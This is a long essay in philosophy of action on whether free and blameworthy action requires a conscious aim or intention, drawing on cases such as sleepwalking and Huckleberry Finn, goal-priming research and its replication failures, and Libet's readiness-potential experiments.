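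Levy draws two conclusions about responsibility from this. The first is that Parks lacked the control that responsibility requires. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people have this control over an act only if whatever produces it responds to reasons, including moral reasons, in a regular and understandable pattern, and a script does not respond in this way. The second is that the stabbing did not express Parks's values, because he never assessed the facts that made it terrible against those values. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy describes a kind of responsibility that the philosopher Gary Watson calls attributability, which people have for an act when it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value. If Levy is right, Parks was not responsible for the stabbing even in this sense.

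Scripts explain some cases of sleepwalking better than others. One woman who had taken the insomnia drug zolpidem got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She remembered none of it. Typing and pressing "send" may be automatic, but it is less clear that inviting someone to dinner tomorrow is a series of movements in which each triggers the next. Levy can accept that she did something complicated, as long as she would not have adjusted to news outside her routine, such as learning that she would be away the next day, but nobody tested whether she would have.

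Sleepwalkers also differ from people who are awake in too many ways to show exactly what free action requires. Parks was unaware of his surroundings, his victims and apparently his own aim, if he had one. Any of these kinds of unawareness could explain why he was not to blame.

The science behind Levy's explanation is also disputed. In *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, Hatcher (2022) notes that Chandra Sripada denies that flexible control needs this kind of wide integration of information, and that Liad Mudrik and colleagues (2011) deny that only consciousness can provide it. Either objection, if correct, would break the link between consciousness and control that Levy relies on.

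Levy's cases of people who are awake more clearly separate awareness of an aim from awareness of moral facts. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. People rated the man as better qualified either way, and they gave more weight to whichever strength he had. They knew they were trying to pick the better candidate, so they were conscious of their aim. Levy still thinks they were not directly responsible for the sexism of their choice, because they were unaware of it. In *Implicit bias and moral responsibility*, he says that implicit attitudes fairly obviously block deliberate control, and that philosophers should accept what their theories imply about such cases even when it is counterintuitive.

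Levy judges the Good Samaritan experiment differently. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent theology students across campus to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Of the students in a hurry, 10 percent stopped to help, compared with 63 percent of those who had time. Those who hurried past may not have known how much being late affected them, but they apparently knew that the man needed help, so Levy thinks they could be responsible.

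An act can therefore meet the consciousness condition but not Levy's. Someone choosing a police chief can be conscious of her aim but unaware of what makes her choice wrong. If Levy is right, she may have chosen freely without being to blame for the sexism.

### Huckleberry Finn

Many philosophers think people can deserve praise for acting on reasons they do not recognise as moral. Their favourite example is Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, which Jonathan Bennett brought into the debate in 1974. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. He believes this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. But when he meets two slave hunters, he can't do it. He tells them the man on his raft is white, and then that the man is Huck's father and has smallpox. Afterwards Huck thinks he has done wrong.

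In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett describes Huck's situation as a conflict between sympathy and morality as Huck understands it. By sympathy he means a feeling for someone in trouble, which is not in itself a judgement about what one ought to do. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck acted on something better than a feeling. While they travelled together, Huck kept noticing things about Jim that showed Jim to be a full person like himself, and he began to treat him as one, even apologising to him. Huck never drew the conclusion that Jim was a full person, but Arpaly thinks he was responding to Jim's personhood, which is what makes it right to help him.

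Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing if they do it for the reasons that make it right. They don't need to believe that those are the right reasons, and wanting to do right isn't enough. She imagines an extremist, Ron, who wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he believes that only killing fellow Jews is wrong. Ron does the right thing because he thinks it is right, but he deserves no credit, since he would have been willing to kill her if she had not been Jewish.

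James Montmarquet objects that Huck's act is not praiseworthy, because Huck doesn't believe he should help Jim and so can't act on that belief. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck, and holds that we can learn something from his case about many of our everyday moral responses to other people. Levy would question whether Huck's unrecognised reasons reflect his values. In *The importance of awareness*, he argues that we should identify people's values with their conscious attitudes, because having a value means having a set of dispositions that unconscious attitudes do not produce. Arpaly can reply that we know people whose conscious opinions are a poor guide to their values. She describes a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* about and preaches selfishness, but loses sleep helping his classmates.

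In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton argues that philosophers have misread the story. People with blindsight can respond to things they seem not to see, and Holton calls what Arpaly finds in Huck "moral blindsight". He thinks Huck does not have it. For his public readings, Twain added a line in which Huck, paddling off to betray Jim, says "I couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck is confused about what is right when he lies to the slave hunters, and that some of what moves him already looks moral to him.

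Arpaly has said her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant, since she needs only a boy who could be as she describes. Holton replies that readers admire Huck after many pages about his friendship with Jim, so we can't change what goes on in Huck's head and assume they would admire him just as much. He also thinks real cases of moral blindsight must be rare, because people like to think well of themselves, and someone acting for good reasons will usually notice those reasons. Sympathy also tends to make people believe that the other person matters, much as seeing something tends to make them believe it is there.

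Holton does not rule out moral blindsight. Zoë Johnson King had argued that a person who has no idea that she is doing a certain kind of thing does it only by accident, and so can't deserve credit for it. Holton's counterexample is steering a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean. Hardly any cyclists know they do this, but they don't do it by accident. They learned to do it, and they do it reliably whenever they need to turn.

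Even if Arpaly is right about Huck, he is not a counterexample to the claim that free action requires a conscious aim. He is trying to keep the slave hunters away from the raft, and he could hardly make up a story about a father with smallpox without knowing that this was his aim. But he doesn't recognise that he has a good moral reason to do it. Similarly, the student who helps his classmates knows that he is trying to help them, even if he thinks he shouldn't.

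### The dog in the car

George Sher rejects what he calls the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they consciously choose to do. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes Alessandra, who goes to collect her children from school on a hot day and has to spend several hours sorting out a story of misbehaviour and unfair punishment. She forgets that the family dog is in the locked car. Sher thinks she is to blame, although she never consciously chose to leave the dog to suffer.

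A common reply is that Alessandra is to blame only for something earlier, such as never having learned to be less forgetful. Hatcher finds a later fault. When Alessandra shut the car door, she knew that the dog was inside and that the day was hot. That gave her a reason to make sure she would remember, but she didn't. He therefore thinks that people who defend a role for consciousness can agree with Sher that she is to blame for something she did, or failed to do, that day.

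Alessandra's forgetting the dog, like Ruth's forgetting a promise to post the letter, is not a free action. So even if Sher is right about blame, his example does not suggest that people can act freely without being conscious of an aim.

Hatcher holds that people can be to blame only for what they do because of, or in spite of, a reason they are conscious of. By "conscious" he means that the reason is available to them in their reasoning at the time. Ordinary people also seem to think that awareness matters, according to a survey by Joshua Shepherd that Hatcher cites. The survey described someone who punches a person standing in the blind half of his visual field, and respondents were less likely to blame him than someone with normal sight. Hatcher argues that only persons can be to blame, so blame must require a kind of control that only persons have, and that the ability to reason distinguishes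 persons. A critic who follows Arpaly could answer that only persons can grasp moral reasons at all, even unconsciously, so responding to one unconsciously would be enough. Hatcher thinks this reply works only if we place an arbitrary restriction on moral theory.

He disagrees with Levy about the man who takes the widow's bag, whom he calls Zac. Suppose that Zac's belief that she is poor makes him hesitate, but an unconscious desire to impress his dead father, who admired boldness, moves him to take the bag. On Levy's account, Zac is to blame only if the morally important fact guides what he does, and here it doesn't. Yet Zac seems plainly to blame, since he takes the bag despite believing that the widow is poor.

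Zac is a harder case for the consciousness condition than Huck or Alessandra, because he presumably knows that he is taking the bag but does not know what he is taking it for. If he takes it freely, people can act freely without being conscious of all their further aims, just as Aquinas allowed that someone following an order need not know what the order is for. But Zac lacks some of the control that Ruth has. He can ask himself whether to rob a poor widow, but not whether his father's approval is worth a theft, or whether his dead father can give it, because he does not know that he is looking for it.

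## Do people pursue goals of which they are unaware?

Philosophers invented Zac, who takes a widow's bag to impress his dead father without knowing it, and the Ruth who walks down the longer street because of an aim she never noticed. Since the 1990s, psychologists have claimed to produce real cases in the laboratory, usually by priming, which means exposing people to a word or picture and seeing whether it affects what they do next without their realising it. In goal priming, the word or picture relates to something people often want, such as success or company, and the researchers look for signs that people have begun to pursue it.

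People in these experiments may be unaware of the cue, of the link between the cue and the goal, or of the goal itself. Suppose a poster of a postbox in Ruth's office causes her to post a letter to her sister that evening. She may never have noticed the poster, or she may have noticed it without realising that it had anything to do with the letter. Or she may not know, as she walks to the postbox, that she is trying to get a letter to her sister.

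The only ignorance that bears on the consciousness condition is ignorance of the goal. Ruth can meet the condition without having seen the poster, just as she could meet it without knowing that the keys beside her letter affected her.

### Words in a puzzle

The best-known experiments are in *The Automated Will* (Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues, 2001). In the first, 78 people did a word-search puzzle. For some, the puzzle contained words such as "compete", "succeed" and "win", and for the rest it contained neutral words such as "ranch" and "carpet". Everyone then did more word searches, and those who had seen the achievement words found more of the hidden words. The difference was large. Cohen's *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between individuals, was about 0.70. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person from the achievement-word group would find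 more words than one from the other group about 69 percent of the time.

In another experiment, a five-minute wait between the puzzles more than doubled the effect. Bargh and his colleagues took this as a sign that the words had activated a goal, because they expected a goal to grow stronger until the person attains it. They also primed people with words about cooperation, and those people cooperated more in an economic game.

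Participants could see the achievement words, so they were aware of the cue. When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, they did not think the first puzzle had affected their performance on the second, so they were unaware of the cue's effect. But someone circling words in a word search presumably knows that she is trying to find them. The achievement words may have made people try harder at something they were already consciously trying to do. If so, the experiment is not evidence against the consciousness condition.

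*Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions*, a review of research on conscious and unconscious control, reports that participants are typically unaware of how such words influence them. It then concludes that people start and regulate the behaviour with no conscious awareness of the process. But people can know that they are trying hard without knowing why.

### Hidden cues and a reward signal

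In *The Unconscious Will*, a review in *Science*, Custers and Aarts (2010) put more weight on subliminal cues, which appear too briefly or faintly for people to notice, than on words people can read. Someone who can read the word "win" might form a conscious intention to do well while reading it.

Custers and Aarts also proposed a mechanism. People learn which movements lead to which results, so just thinking of a result prepares the movements that produce it. When someone thinks of grabbing a cup of coffee, her arm makes the right movements without her knowing which muscles it uses. William James described this in 1890, and psychologists call it the ideomotor principle. But if people acted on every result that came to mind, they would never finish anything, so Custers and Aarts suggest that the brain also registers how rewarding the result is. If the thought of a goal comes with a positive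 signal, the person puts effort into the goal, persists with it and finds new ways to reach it, unless a more rewarding goal replaces it. They argue that none of these steps requires consciousness.

The positive signal can come from the person's past. Someone who has enjoyed parties associates socialising with a good feeling, so a hidden word about socialising brings up both the idea and the feeling. The signal can also come from the situation, as when a child sees his mother smile while she eats a cookie.

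In one of their experiments, young adults had to squeeze a handgrip when a start sign appeared. Some had first been shown hidden words about physical exertion, either alone or together with positive words such as "good" or "nice". The exertion words alone made people start squeezing earlier, but only people shown both kinds of words together squeezed harder and for longer. This fits the proposal that the goal representation prepares the movement and the reward signal supplies the effort.

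Another team let people earn money by squeezing a handgrip. Before each squeeze, a picture of a pound or a penny showed how much was at stake. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture was subliminal.

Participants in both handgrip experiments were unaware of the cue, but they knew they were supposed to squeeze, and in the second experiment they also knew that squeezing earned money. They were unaware only of a reason to squeeze harder.

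A third experiment comes closer to showing an unnoticed goal. Custers and Aarts showed some of a group of teenagers and young adults hidden words about socialising, then tested everyone's skill with a computer mouse. They told everyone that if enough time was left at the end, there would be a lottery for tickets to a student party. Those who had seen the socialising words worked faster, especially if they had strong positive associations with socialising. Clicking a mouse quickly is not a habitual way of socialising, so the behaviour does not look like a fixed response to a word.

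The researchers also asked participants how motivated they had been, and found that priming affected their speed independently of their answers. Custers and Aarts report the same pattern in most studies of subliminal goal priming. People who work harder often say they were more motivated, but the hidden words don't change what they say. Their answers are at least a measure of whether they were aware of the goal, which the puzzle experiments lacked.

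Asking participants to rate their motivation after the task is not a very good measure, because the question comes late and the rating may be too coarse to pick up a small change. It also asks how strong an aim is, and people can know that they would like to go to a party without knowing how much that desire is speeding up their hand movements. The reports also sometimes change. *The Addict in Us all*, a paper on desire and self-control, describes an earlier study in which Aarts and Custers subliminally paired goals with something pleasant, and participants then said that they wanted the goals more. Those participants were conscious of wanting the goal, even though they could not have said why.

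### What happened when others tried

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated Bargh's word-search experiment. Bargh no longer had the original puzzles, so they made new ones. Each student drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so the experimenter didn't know who had the achievement words. Among the 98 students in the analysis, those who had seen these words found slightly fewer words on average (17.8 against 19.4, *d* = −0.24), a difference small enough to be chance. In a second experiment, which added the five-minute wait and had 66 usable participants, the two groups averaged 19.28 and 19.29.

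Bargh suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might have mattered. Harris and colleagues replied that other researchers had reported priming effects over the internet, with no experimenter present.

If the true effect were 0.70, their first experiment would have had a 93 percent chance of detecting it and their second an 80 percent chance. If it were 0.20, both chances would have been below 20 percent. Detecting an effect that small four times in five requires nearly 800 people. So these failures are good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. Pooling their first experiment with Bargh's gives *d* = 0.16, with a margin of error from −0.14 to 0.46.

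The replication record is worse for social priming in general, which includes goals but also, for example, whether words about old age make people walk slowly. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat social priming experiments as exactly as possible. Of the 18 attempts whose team included someone who had worked on the original study, 12 succeeded, and the average effect across all 18 was 0.40. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002.

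Some defenders say that priming depends on subtle features of the setting that nobody fully understands. If so, the original researchers might be better at getting those features right. But a researcher who hopes for an effect also has more reason to keep analysing the data until one appears. Mac Giolla and colleagues agree with the psychologist Daniel Simons that a finding is of doubtful value if only its discoverers can produce it, under conditions they cannot specify.

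Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem to contradict all this. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues pooled 133 studies that used words connected to an action or goal. They found an average effect of 0.33 or 0.35, depending on the method, and thought selective publication had biased it only slightly. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) pooled 351 studies with a wider range of cues and found an average effect of 0.37, which they say stayed stable when they corrected for unpublished results. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports an effect of 0.44 for achievement words and pictures.

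Selective publication could explain why the average effect is 0.37 in the literature but zero when independent teams check. In an experiment the size of Bargh's, with 78 people in two equal groups, a result is statistically significant only if *d* is at least about 0.45. If journals published only significant results from such experiments, every published effect, and therefore their average, would be at least that large, even if the words did nothing. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, attributes the priming literature's results to this kind of selection, together with small samples and flexible analysis. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* found signs of the same problems in experiments outside the laboratory, which had only 683 participants in total.

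Statistical corrections can estimate how much is missing, but they disagree. *Implicit and explicit influences of religious cognition on Dictator Game transfers*, a rather extreme example, pools nine experiments on whether reminders of religion make people share more money. The uncorrected effect was 0.21. One correction, which tends to correct too little, reduced it to 0.09. Another, which tends to correct too much, gave −0.45, which would mean that the reminders made people share much less. So although Dai and colleagues found that their estimate survived correction, new experiments by people with no stake in the result are better evidence.

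The original effects also seem oddly large. People recognise "nurse" faster when they have just read "doctor", a finding that researchers have repeated many times. This is about as direct as an effect of one word on another could be, so one would expect a word to affect a person's goals less than it affects her recognition of the next word. Yet Harris and colleagues mention a set of data on this kind of word priming in which *d* was only 0.06, while well-known goal-priming studies reported effects between 0.5 and 1.

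Achievement words in a puzzle probably have either no effect on later performance or a much smaller one than Bargh reported. The evidence from the coin experiment is somewhat stronger, because it compared each person's squeezes with that same person's other squeezes, and the dependable findings about word recognition come from designs like this. Mac Giolla and colleagues left such designs out, so their average of zero doesn't cover it. However, the similar results with mental tasks that Custers and Aarts cite come from papers they wrote with a colleague. The people squeezing for coins also knew what they were trying to do. The mouse experiment offers the best candidate for an unnoticed goal, but it belongs to the kind of research that has fared worst.

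### Getting one's own reasons wrong

Other evidence that people misunderstand their own behaviour doesn't depend on priming. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices largely by guessing what would normally cause such choices, much as an onlooker would.

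Ben Newell and David Shanks offered a different explanation in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). The shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. Position would then have affected only the order in which they compared the pairs, and a shopper who said she chose the last pair for its quality would have been right about her reason.

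In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13 percent of these trials, and in no more than 26 percent if those who later claimed to have suspected something are included. One participant explained the choice by saying they liked earrings, although the woman they had originally chosen wore none. The researchers call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

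In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found the same effect with opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two of each person's answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer when they read their answers back, and many then argued for it.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) showed that guided recall can reduce this blindness. They repeated the experiment with the faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With that help, participants detected the switch 80 percent of the time. So people may know more about their choices than they can report when asked without warning.

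These mistakes do not show that anyone lacked a conscious aim. The shoppers knew they were looking for the best stockings, and the people looking at faces knew they were picking the more attractive one. The shoppers may have missed an influence on their choice, and the others forgot or never registered which face they had picked.

The findings do make unnoticed goals harder to detect, because researchers learn whether people were aware of a goal by asking them. If people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in what they did, someone who says after a test that she was trying to do well may be inferring this from how hard she worked. Custers and Aarts make this point themselves. But a participant who says she had no such aim may also be wrong, because she may have been briefly conscious of it and then forgotten.

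### Would such an act be free?

Suppose better experiments one day confirm what the early ones seemed to show, and Ruth's unnoticed aim of posting her letter comes from a hidden word on her screen at work. On the way home she even walks round some roadworks to reach the postbox. Does she post the letter freely?

Ruth arguably did not act freely when the hidden word on the screen led her to post the letter, because she had no opportunity to ask whether posting it was worth the walk, or whether she still wanted to send it. Aquinas would say that the end moved her at once, as a bone moves a dog. The act can't be unfree just because the word, and not Ruth, started it. If a colleague had mentioned her sister aloud, the aim would have had an equally external beginning, and Ruth would still have been free to think "not in this weather". The hidden word deprived her of the chance to consider the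 aim, and anyone who thinks she was unfree must say that this chance matters.

The case for saying yes starts from the mechanism that Custers and Aarts propose, in which the word moves Ruth only if she associates a positive feeling with the idea of writing to her sister. If she has had that feeling for years, the act reflects something she cares about. Her behaviour also adapts to obstacles, whereas an anarchic hand grasps the cup whatever the patient wants. Arpaly praises Huckleberry Finn for responding to reasons he doesn't recognise, and she might see Ruth's walk as a more ordinary example of the same thing.

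But the mechanism has a second source of reward, which undermines this defence in some cases. Experimenters can supply the positive signal by flashing "nice" beside the word for the goal. If Ruth didn't care about writing to her sister until a screen paired that goal with "nice", her walk would be just as flexible and effortful, but much closer to carrying out a hypnotist's suggestion. She is equally unaware of her goal in both cases, so if we are readier to call the first walk free, that must be because of how the goal relates to the rest of what she wants.

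A defender of the inherited version might look for a conscious goal at a higher level. Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous “unconscious” goals that drive behavior*, describes control as a hierarchy in which lower levels are nested inside higher ones, and conscious goals operate at the higher levels. This fits the mouse experiment well, because everyone had consciously agreed to take a test, and any effect of the hidden words occurred within that test. It would also fit Ruth's case if she had decided at breakfast to post the letter, but not if no earlier decision covered it.

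Experiments alone can't settle whether free action requires a conscious aim, because both answers are consistent with any result. Suppose experiments show that some people act on aims of which they are not conscious. Someone who thinks free action requires a conscious aim can conclude that those people do not act freely, while someone who thinks they do act freely can conclude that free action does not require a conscious aim. Deciding between these views takes an argument about what freedom is, such as Aquinas's argument that mastery of an act requires the power to weigh its end.

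Experiments could still test whether people have that power while an unnoticed goal is guiding them. Halfway through the mouse test, a researcher could stop participants and ask what they were hoping to get out of it. Someone who answered "party tickets" would have had access to her aim all along, and would meet the capacity version. The researcher could also announce that the party was off. Participants who kept hurrying anyway would look more like sleepwalkers. Some participants might slow down at the news but be unable to say, however the researcher asked, that they had ever wanted to go. They would be the hardest to classify.

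## Do conscious intentions bring about what people do?

People in the priming experiments may not have been conscious of their goals. Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist in San Francisco, raised a worry about people who are. Suppose Ruth stands at the postbox, conscious of intending to post her letter, and posts it. If unconscious activity in her brain had already set her hand moving, her conscious intention may have come too late to cause the movement. She would then fail the causal condition, and the same might be true of everyone else.

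### Libet's experiment

Electrical activity called the readiness potential builds up slowly over the top of the head before people move voluntarily, sometimes for a second or more. On the traditional view of free will, as Libet (1999) explained, a conscious decision causes the brain to act. The decision should therefore come before the readiness potential or along with it, but nobody had measured whether it did.

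*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reported results from five students. Each student watched a spot of light travel round a dial once every 2.56 seconds. After the first lap, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they liked. In most sessions the experimenters also asked the students "to let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move. Each student noted where the spot was when they first became aware of wanting to move, and reported the position a few seconds after moving.

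Meanwhile, electrodes recorded activity from the scalp and the forearm muscle. A single scalp recording is too noisy to show the build-up, so a computer averaged 40 stretches of recording, each from just before a movement, with the moment the muscle became active as time zero. Activity unrelated to moving tended to cancel out, while activity that regularly came before a movement remained.

When the students said they had planned none of the 40 movements, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but they reported first wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before. To test how accurately the students read the dial, the experimenters also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random moments. On average, the students placed these about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for that error puts their awareness of wanting to move about 150 milliseconds before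 the movement, which widens the gap between the start of the build-up and awareness.

Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to do it. They thought consciousness could still affect the outcome, because a person has 150 to 200 milliseconds to veto the movement after becoming aware of the decision. Some students reported feeling an urge and letting it pass. The researchers also thought conscious control might work normally when someone deliberates before acting.

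The veto is also a decision, so one can ask what comes before it. *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) describes an experiment in which people chose on some trials between pressing a key quickly and holding back for a moment. Brain activity from before the signal to choose predicted which they would do. The veto therefore doesn't help anyone who thinks a free decision can have no unconscious antecedents. But that is a very demanding view of freedom. Ruth's decision at breakfast had antecedents she knew nothing about, and that alone is no reason to think she didn't make it.

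### Urges and thresholds

One can conclude that the brain decides first only if the activity 550 milliseconds before the movement is a decision. Mele thinks it is more likely to be an urge, or something that leads to one. Intending to do something, unlike wanting to, means having settled on doing it. Ruth can want both to post her letter and to get out of the rain, but once she intends to post it, she has stopped weighing the two. Libet's instructions did not distinguish these states. The experimenters used the words "urge", "intention" and "decision" with the students, who mostly chose "wanting" or "urge".

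Mele supports his reading with reaction times. People who have agreed to flex as soon as they hear a tone do so a little over 200 milliseconds after it sounds. They presumably don't intend to flex *now* until they hear it. If such an intention takes about 200 milliseconds to produce a movement, it would be odd for the same kind of intention to take 550 milliseconds in Libet's experiment. The students' reports, which put the intention 200 milliseconds before the movement, fit the shorter time rather well.

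The averaging raises another difficulty, which Bayne also takes from Mele. Libet's computer kept a recording only when the muscle became active, so the average left out any occasions when the same brain activity built up and then subsided without movement. Nobody can therefore tell from the data how reliably the build-up leads to action.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, go further and suggest that the slow build-up is largely a product of the averaging. Suppose someone averaged a river's water level over the days before each of its 40 most recent floods. The average would climb smoothly to the top of the bank. This could happen without any particular event starting the climb, even if the level had been rising and falling at random all year, because the average includes only the rises that ended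 in a flood.

On their model, activity in the brain drifts up and down in this way, and a movement begins when the level happens to cross a threshold. In symbols,

du = (I − ku)dt + cξ√dt

where *u* is the level of activity and *du* is its change over a brief time *dt*. *I* is a weak, steady push, which comes from the subject's having agreed to move at some point. The term *ku* is a leak, which drains activity faster the more of it there is, and *cξ* is random noise. The push raises the level towards *I/k*, which is too low to cross the threshold. After that the level wanders until a chance fluctuation takes it over. The model reproduces both the shape of the early readiness potential and the spread of times that people wait before moving.

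Libet and his colleagues considered an account like this in 1983. They objected that something must still start the drift towards the threshold when the readiness potential begins. In Schurger's model, nothing has to start it then, because the push is there throughout the trial and nothing special happens 550 milliseconds before the movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, a review of research on brain rhythms, puts the decision in this model at about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to when people report becoming aware of it, so Libet's gap would more or less disappear.

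Schurger and colleagues also tested a prediction of the model. They had people press a button at will, but sometimes interrupted them with a sound that they had to respond to at once. If activity is always drifting, some sounds will happen to arrive when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond to those sounds fastest. In the recordings, fast responses did follow a slow build-up that had begun well before the sound. This build-up could not have been preparation for the response, because the subjects could not predict the sound.

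But random drift may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target on a screen, with the option of skipping ahead when they chose. In other trials, the experimenters told them when to skip. Brain recordings varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, and this decrease was greater when people chose the moment themselves. The model could reproduce the pattern only with the added assumption that noise falls in a regular way before self-chosen acts, which suggests that some consistent preparation takes place.

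### The clock and the latest evidence

Libet's other figure, the 200 milliseconds, is less reliable than it looks. His students reported *moving*, on average, about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reviews many later experiments that cast doubt on such reports. In one, William Banks and Eve Isham gave people a button with no click they could feel, and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after each press. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to press. A beep after the press can't have changed when they decided, so they must have inferred the time of the decision partly from its apparent result.

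Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett used a different method and got a very different answer. They had people move whenever they liked, but cancel the movement if they heard a tone while already thinking of making it. From the movements that the tones eliminated, they estimated that people had access to an intention about 1.4 seconds before moving. The readiness potential still began earlier, about 2.2 seconds before movement.

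The order of events that Libet found has held up better than his explanation of it. In a meta-analysis summarised by Triggiani and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2021) found that brain activity began on average 479 milliseconds before reported awareness, though only six published studies had measured both. Dominik and colleagues (2018) repeated nearly all of the original experiment and found that awareness came about 100 milliseconds later than Libet had reported.

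One of the experiments in the review is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a clock. Schneider and colleagues (2013) trained a computer to predict from brain recordings when a person was about to move, and asked what the person was thinking whenever it made a prediction. In about 30 percent of cases, the person was not thinking of moving. Roughly 15 percent of the predictions were false alarms. In the remaining 15 percent, according to the review, the brain had formed an intention without the person's knowledge. Schurger could reply that brain activity had only drifted close to the threshold, which need not amount to intending anything. The experiment doesn't show which description is right, but on either one, something that makes movement more likely can happen before the person knows of it.

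Triggiani and colleagues doubt that any of this is compelling evidence against free will. Mele, Schurger and others who had already criticised Libet co-wrote the review, so it does not come from outside the dispute. *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, concludes that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, but its introduction still describes the signal's role in starting an action as contested.

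### Choices that matter

Nothing depended on when Libet's students flexed their wrists. Libet saw this as an advantage, since no outside reason could have controlled their choice of when to move. But it also makes their choice unlike most of the choices people want to be free to make. When Ruth decides whether to tell her sister some bad news, for example, she has reasons for and against telling her.

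Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared the two kinds of choice directly. People pressed one of two buttons to choose between two charities. In some trials, their choice could send $1,000 to the charity they picked and nothing to the other. In the rest, both charities stood to get $500 whichever button they pressed. The movement was the same, but the usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference and was largely absent before those that did. This fits Schurger's model well, because random fluctuations might determine which button people press when they have no reason to prefer either, but wouldn't be needed when they have a reason.

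The experiment blocks the inference from wrist movements to decisions in general, so Libet's findings don't bear on most of what people care about. The result doesn't establish that consciousness makes the important decisions, though, because unconscious preparation might take a form that this signal doesn't pick up.

A better-known study, by Soon and colleagues (2008), has a similar limit. They used brain scans to predict, about seven seconds ahead, whether people would press a button with their left or right hand. The predictions were right only slightly more often than chance, and the choice was again arbitrary. A faint leaning towards one hand could explain that accuracy, and people can lean towards one option and then choose the other.

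### Planning when and where

All of these experiments concern proximal intentions, which people form at the moment of acting. Ruth's decision at breakfast was a distal intention, and the case that conscious distal intentions affect behaviour is much stronger. It rests mainly on work that the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer began in the 1990s. He distinguished intending to reach a goal from having an *implementation intention*, a plan of the form "If I am in situation X, I will do Y". Ruth might intend to write to her sister this week, for example, and also form the implementation intention "If I pass the postbox on Friday, I will post the letter".

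Sheina Orbell, Sarah Hodgkins and Paschal Sheeran (1997) asked some of the women in a study to write down when and where they would examine their breasts for early signs of cancer during the next month. Among the women who already strongly intended to do so, all of those who wrote down a time and place later reported having done it, compared with 53 percent of those who did not.

Another experiment, by Veronika Brandstätter, Angelika Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001), makes it less likely that the women who wrote a plan simply felt more obliged to please the researchers. Hospital patients in withdrawal from opiates were asked to write a short CV by the end of the afternoon. Half planned when and where they would write it, and the other half planned when and where they would eat lunch. Eight of the ten patients who planned the CV handed one in, and none of the ten who planned lunch did. The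 groups were tiny, but both had made a conscious plan for the researchers, and only planning the CV helped patients write it.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. In 2024, Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer pooled 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. Like the supporters of goal priming, they were reviewing a literature that one of them had started. But a separate team, Ariane Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues (2013), also found an effect of about 0.3 in a review limited to physical activity. The benefit is probably real but smaller than the early studies suggested.

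Mele argued in *Effective Intentions* that such findings are evidence that conscious intentions help bring about what people do. Women who wrote down a time and place for the examination generally carried it out at about that time and in that place. The obvious explanation is that their conscious decisions helped lead them to do it. Mele's claim is about conscious intentions or whatever in the brain underlies them, so that it does not depend on a solution to the mind-body problem.

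Gollwitzer thinks these plans, though used to defend conscious control, work by passing control of the action to the situation. Once Ruth has linked the postbox to the letter, seeing the box makes her reach for her bag with little further thought. The experiments therefore support only the inherited version of the claim, not the strict one, since a plan seems to help by sparing people the need to decide again when the time comes.

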